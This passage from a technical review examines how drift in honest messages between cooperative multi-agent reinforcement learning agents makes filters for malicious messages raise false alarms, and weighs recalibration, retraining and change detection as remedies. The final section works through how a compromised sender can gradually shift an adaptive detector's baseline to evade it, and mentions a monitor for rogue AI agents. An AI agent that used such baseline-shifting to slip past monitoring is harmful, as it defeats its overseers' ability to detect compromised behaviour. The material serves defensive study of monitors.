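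Separately trained agents also differ in how they move, so part of the loss may not come from messages. Lo and colleagues did not mix agents that have no communication channel, which would have shown how large this part of the loss is.

A team's policies can keep changing while its return stays steady. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao et al., 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic and power grids. It found that a team's robustness could keep changing after its performance had levelled off. The study did not cover messages, and there seems to be no published measurement of how fast a trained team's messages drift.

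### How drift becomes false alarms

Even modest drift in honest messages can make most of a detector's alarms false, because honest messages far outnumber malicious ones. For example, a receiver with four teammates might get 240 messages in a 60-step episode, 6 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious messages and flags 1% of the 234 honest ones would average 5.4 correct flags and 2.3 false ones, so about 70% of its flags would be right.

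Suppose the detector measures how far a message lies from its expected value, and honest messages follow a Gaussian distribution. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations on either side. If the honest messages then shift by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes

$$P(|Z+1| > 2.58) = P(Z > 1.58) + P(Z < -3.58) \approx 5.8\%$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The detector now flags 13.5 honest messages per episode. If it still catches 5.4 malicious ones, about 29% of its flags are right. The table gives the same calculation for other shifts.

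| Shift in honest messages (standard deviations) | False-alarm rate | Honest messages flagged per episode | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.7 | 54% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 13.5 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 33.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 66.1 | 8% |

False alarms can be more common when messages have several entries, because small shifts add up. If a message has eight independent entries and each shifts by one standard deviation, a test on the total distance has a false-alarm rate of about 25%, compared with 5.8% for a single entry. Fewer than one in ten flagged messages is then corrupted.

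The example assumes that the detection rate stays at 90%, which holds if the attacker replaces messages and keeps sending the same replacements. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation to the clean message, drift changes the detection rate. Without drift, the detector catches a perturbation of about 3.9 standard deviations 90% of the time. If the honest messages drift by one standard deviation in the same direction as the perturbation, it catches 99% of the attacks. If they drift by the same amount in the opposite direction, the attack partly cancels the drift and the detector catches only 61%.

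### What the reconstructor does to honest messages

Xue and colleagues also trained their reconstructor on honest messages so that a false alarm would do little harm, but it saw only the old honest messages. In the invented example from the CommNet team, the attacker changed (0.8, −0.2) to (−0.4, 0.9), and the reconstructor turned this into (0.6, −0.1). Suppose that after further training, an honest agent sends (−0.4, 0.9) because that is now the team's code for the same situation. The reconstructor would still output (0.6, −0.1), converting the message into a code the receivers no longer use. The squared error is 1.0² + 1.0² = 2, not far below the 2.65 that the original attack caused. If the filter always flags one message per step, this happens throughout every episode.

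A module that replaces flagged messages with predictions has a similar problem. In the Gaussian example, when the honest messages shift by one standard deviation, the average squared error of a replacement after a false alarm rises only from 8.4 to 9.2 times the usual prediction error. But false alarms become nearly six times as common, so the total error they add over an episode rises from about 20 to 124. The errors also point in the same direction because the replacements are still centred on the old average.

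There seems to be no published test of the filter by Xue and colleagues on a team whose honest messages had changed, so it is unknown how much these errors would reduce the team's return.

### A filter that failed after the team retrained

*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) came closest to such a test, with a simpler filter. It used Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage game, in which a self-interested agent learns to send false maps. Training had three stages of 6 million steps each. First, five cooperative agents learned the game. Next, the self-interested agent learned to exploit them while their policies were frozen. Finally, the cooperative agents retrained while the self-interested agent was frozen. The test team had one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones.

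The filter was a variational autoencoder trained on messages from the training environment. It compressed each incoming message into a low-dimensional random vector. If the vector's length exceeded a chosen limit, the filter rejected the message without replacing it.

Before the cooperative agents retrained, the team covered about as much of the map with this filter as with the alternative that Piazza and Behzadan propose. After the agents retrained, the filter was ineffective and rejected more honest messages. Piazza and Behzadan think the retrained agents' messages most likely fell outside the range the filter had learned.

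The results appear only as curves and average counts, so the size of the drop is hard to state. The experiment also covers only one source of drift, adaptation to a misleading teammate. Agents that continued to train without such a teammate might change their messages less.

Piazza and Behzadan say that the Gaussian-process filter of Mitchell and colleagues is just as rigid, but they didn't test it. The claim may be too strong, because that system's messages come from an autoencoder trained on observations. If the autoencoder stays frozen, the agents can learn new actions without changing how they encode messages.

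### Checking actions against messages

Their alternative asks whether a sender behaves as if its own message were true. Agents send their observations in a form that designers can read, and each receiver works out what it would have done with the reported observation. It then compares this with what the sender did:

$$\Delta = \hat V(o_j, a_i) - \hat V(o_j, a_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the observation that sender $j$ reported, $a_i$ is the action that receiver $i$ would take in that situation, and $a_j$ is the action the receiver saw the sender take. The function $\hat V$ is the receiver's estimate of how good an action is. The sender's action counts as consistent if $\Delta$ is at most a threshold $\rho$.

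Suppose the self-interested agent reports that the cells to the north are already covered and those to the east are free. On that map, going east is worth 5.0 and going north 3.2. If the agent then goes north to collect the cells it claimed were covered, $\Delta$ is $5.0 - 3.2 = 1.8$. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the action counts as inconsistent with the message.

Each receiver starts with a trust of 1 in every sender. At each step, trust rises if the sender took the action the receiver would have taken and falls if it didn't. The rise is 3.7 times the number of consistent actions so far divided by the number of steps, and the fall is calculated the same way from the inconsistent actions. A sender with no earlier inconsistent actions therefore loses no trust for an action that differs from the receiver's choice but is worth only slightly less.

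The multiplier of 3.7 can make trust change sharply after a single action. If a sender's first inconsistent action comes at step 2, its trust falls by 1.85, from 1 to below zero. If it comes at step 20, trust falls by only 0.19. A sender with eight consistent and two inconsistent actions at step 10 gains 2.96 for a match and loses 0.74 for a mismatch. Trust should stay between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but the published rule does not enforce these limits. If it did, a single match would often restore trust fully.

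The check kept working after the cooperative agents retrained, and the team's performance with it did not fall, because the reported observations describe the game in the same terms whatever the agents learn. However, the comparison with the autoencoder is uneven because the check consists of the receivers' policies and value estimates, which had just been retrained, while the autoencoder had not.

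Several conditions have to hold:

- **Similar policies.** The receiver judges the sender by its own policy, so both need the same one, or the receiver needs a copy of the sender's policy and value estimates. A replacement teammate with a different but sensible way of playing would look dishonest.
- **Readable messages.** Agents have to send observations instead of learned codes. These may take more bandwidth, and the gradient attacks of Standen and colleagues were most damaging to teams that shared raw observations.
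- **Verified positions.** Piazza and Behzadan assume that a trusted third party can confirm where each agent is.
- **A sender with its own goal.** The self-interested agent gives itself away because it wants the cells it lies about. An attacker who controls both messages and actions, and cares only about harming the team, could act out its lies.

The check is also one step late, because the receiver has to see the sender's next action before it can judge the message. It misses any corrupted message that wouldn't have changed the sender's best action.

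The check also distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one. This is partly because each of the three honest agents judges two honest teammates but only one self-interested agent, so rates would be more informative than the counts that Piazza and Behzadan give. They tested only one self-interested agent, which had learned to exploit the team before the check was added, so it is unknown how well the check works against several attackers or an attacker that adapts to it.

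### Resetting the threshold

If the detector's scores still separate honest from malicious messages after the drift, a new threshold may be enough. The designer records honest messages from the changed team, computes their scores and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no examples of attacks.

The clearest evidence comes from image classification. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for altered images, with its threshold set to flag 5% of honest images. The table shows the share of honest images flagged after harmless changes, using the original threshold and one recomputed on changed honest images.

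| Harmless change | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Recalibration brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% in every case, without retraining the detector. The old threshold also worked for three of the five changes, so drift doesn't always matter. But the table doesn't include detection rates, and a threshold that stops flagging honest images can also let more attacks through.

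In the message example, if the average honest message shifts by one standard deviation, the designer could restore a 1% false-alarm rate by raising the threshold from 2.58 to 3.33 while still measuring distance from the old average. The detection rate would then fall from 90% to about 70% if the malicious messages don't shift. Measuring distance from the new average would keep the threshold at 2.58, but the designer would also have to estimate that average.

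Recalibration also needs enough honest messages. With 100 honest images, the detector's actual false-alarm rate varied by about 2 percentage points around its average of 5.3%. With 1,000, it varied by 0.6 points. A receiver that gets 240 messages per episode would collect 1,000 in just over four episodes. It would probably need more than 1,000 messages, since those from neighbouring steps are similar and so carry less information than independent ones.

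Honest messages also change within an episode, such as when predators close in on their prey, so a threshold that is right on average can be wrong at every step. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for single agents by comparing abnormal steps with normal steps from the same point in an episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one detector in that benchmark had an AUC of 0.90 without this matching but 0.54, barely above chance, with it, because its scores had mostly tracked how much time had passed. Tests of message filters could have the same flaw if the attacks begin partway through an episode.

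Honest messages are harder to collect once a team is in use, because nobody can be sure which messages are honest. *CyberCane* (2026) tests a method for handling this in phishing filters. It fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores of unlabelled mail, treats the lower-scoring group as legitimate and sets the threshold using only that group. With a target of flagging 1% of legitimate mail, the standard trained filters flagged 5% to 10% on one dataset. On older datasets, the best of them flagged 0.2% to 3.4%. The method assumes that the scores form two groups, and an attacker who keeps messages close to normal would make those groups harder to separate.

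Skipping that step and setting the threshold to flag 1% of all messages would be worse. In the example, the detector would then flag 2.4 messages per episode, so it could catch at most 2.4 of the 6 malicious ones.

None of this repairs the reconstructor. A new threshold only reduces how often the reconstructor handles honest messages.

### Retraining the filter

Retraining is the more thorough remedy, but it takes a lot of work for the filter of Xue and colleagues. The designer needs a simulation of the changed team, the clean version of every corrupted message, and a new attacker, because the old perturbations were learned for the old message code. If a filter was trained as a game, the whole loop of best responses would have to run again. Methods that learn only from honest play, such as a predictor of a teammate's next message, are easier to update because they need only new recordings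 of that play.

The system also needs a way to detect that the filter is out of date. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect changes from the team's return alone. In their task, a speaker sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, they changed the landmark colours, for example from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the learned code might no longer work.

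Their detector averages the return over eight episodes, measures how much this average has varied, and uses a standard statistical test to compare the latest ten values with earlier ones. The table gives results averaged over three runs, with two simpler versions for comparison.

| Detector | Episodes from the change to the first alarm | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average, variation and test | 262 | 8.3 |
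| Average and test | 52 | 300.3 |
| Test on the raw return | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 |

The second detector had the shortest delay, but probably by chance. It raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before the change, so an alarm within 52 episodes is roughly what chance would produce. The full detector raised about one false alarm per 2,400 episodes, so its delay of 262 episodes is better evidence of a real detection. The researchers also compared settings on these same three runs, and some changes made the results much worse. For example, shortening the averaging window to five episodes raised the delay to 674 and the number of false alarms to 21.

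The colour change could disrupt the team's code but had only a subtle effect on the return. The return is therefore a weak signal of changed messages, and a fall in return doesn't show whether the cause was drift or an attack, so a monitor would need to watch the messages as well. The number of senders that change at once is a rough clue to the cause. Learning and changed surroundings tend to affect several senders, while an attack on one agent affects only that agent at first. This test can't distinguish a replaced teammate from an attack, though whoever made the replacement would know about it.

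A detector that scores senders against each other doesn't need a fixed baseline. Murimi's detector compares each traffic light with the rest of its team in the same run, so a change that affects every light equally should matter less, though Murimi didn't test this.

A filter's record against attackers is also poor evidence of how it will handle drift. Li and colleagues found only weak links between robustness to disturbed observations, actions and environments, and between robustness to a small disturbance of all agents and robustness to a large disturbance of one. They describe these as uncorrelated, but their tests show only that correlations across categories are significantly lower than those within them. Still, their second comparison resembles the one between drift, which often changes all senders a little, and an attack, which changes one sender a lot.

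### Keeping the messages the same

A designer could prevent some of the drift instead. One way is to freeze the part of each agent's network that produces messages and let only the rest keep learning. A softer way is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m_{new}(\tau) - m_{old}(\tau) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $m_{old}(\tau)$ is the message the frozen old network would send after history $\tau$, $m_{new}(\tau)$ is the message from the network in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network may then change messages only where the gain in return is worth the cost. Piazza and Behzadan note that their autoencoder's false alarms rose when retraining did nothing to keep messages within its range, which suggests this remedy, but they didn't try it.

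The penalty limits message changes caused by learning and adaptation, but not those caused by changed surroundings. A frozen speaker that has never seen cyan will still produce some message for it, and that message may be unlike any earlier one. The penalty also limits what the team can learn to say. After the colours change, the speaker and listener may need a new code, and a strong penalty would make them slower to learn it.

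Lo and colleagues' method ties messages to the situation by training agents to send similar messages at nearby moments in the same episode and dissimilar messages in different episodes. This may explain why their agents coped best with partners from other training runs. The code can still vary, though, because the training loss depends only on how similar pairs of messages are. Reordering the entries of every message in the same way leaves the loss unchanged but would make the messages unfamiliar to a filter trained on the original order.

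### When the attacker moves the baseline

A detector can follow drift by updating its model of normal messages with every message it accepts, but an attacker can exploit these updates. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) considers this threat for sensor readings in industrial plants, where an attacker introduces slightly false values until the detector accepts the large errors the attacker intended.

Suppose a detector keeps a separate baseline for each sender, accepts any message within 2.58 standard deviations of it, and moves it 1% of the way towards each accepted message. A compromised sender that always sends a value right at the threshold moves its baseline by 0.026 standard deviations per message. After a 60-step episode, the baseline has moved by about 1.5 standard deviations without raising an alarm, and it can keep moving indefinitely.

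With slower updates of 0.1% per message, the attacker needs ten times as long, but the detector also adapts to honest drift ten times more slowly. It takes about 690 messages (11 to 12 episodes) to close half the gap, and honest messages set off extra alarms in the meantime.

A baseline shared by all senders is safer, because honest messages pull it back towards their average. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses how much an attacker can gain when there are limits on its share of the traffic and on the number of false alarms it may cause. In the example, if one of four senders always transmits at the threshold and the honest senders' messages all follow the same distribution, the shared baseline settles about one standard deviation from the honest average. The attacker can then send messages 3.6 standard deviations from that average instead of 2.58. The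 false-alarm rate rises to about 6%, but ordinary drift of the same size has almost the same effect, so the rise may not reveal the attack.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) also uses a shared baseline. Its detector, built for teams of AI agents, compares each agent's internal activations with a running average taken from agents it has classified as normal. The average changes slowly, partly to limit the harm from compromised agents that the detector missed.

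A shared baseline only suits senders whose honest messages look alike. The Overseer reports on enemies that the Roaches can't see, so its messages probably need their own baseline, and so would those of a replacement teammate with a different code. An attacker can move a single-sender baseline most easily, because there are no honest messages from other senders to pull it back. A designer could stop this by keeping a frozen copy of the original baseline and raising an alarm when the current one moves too far from it. But honest drift would eventually set off the alarm too, and someone would then have to find out whether drift or an attack had caused it.
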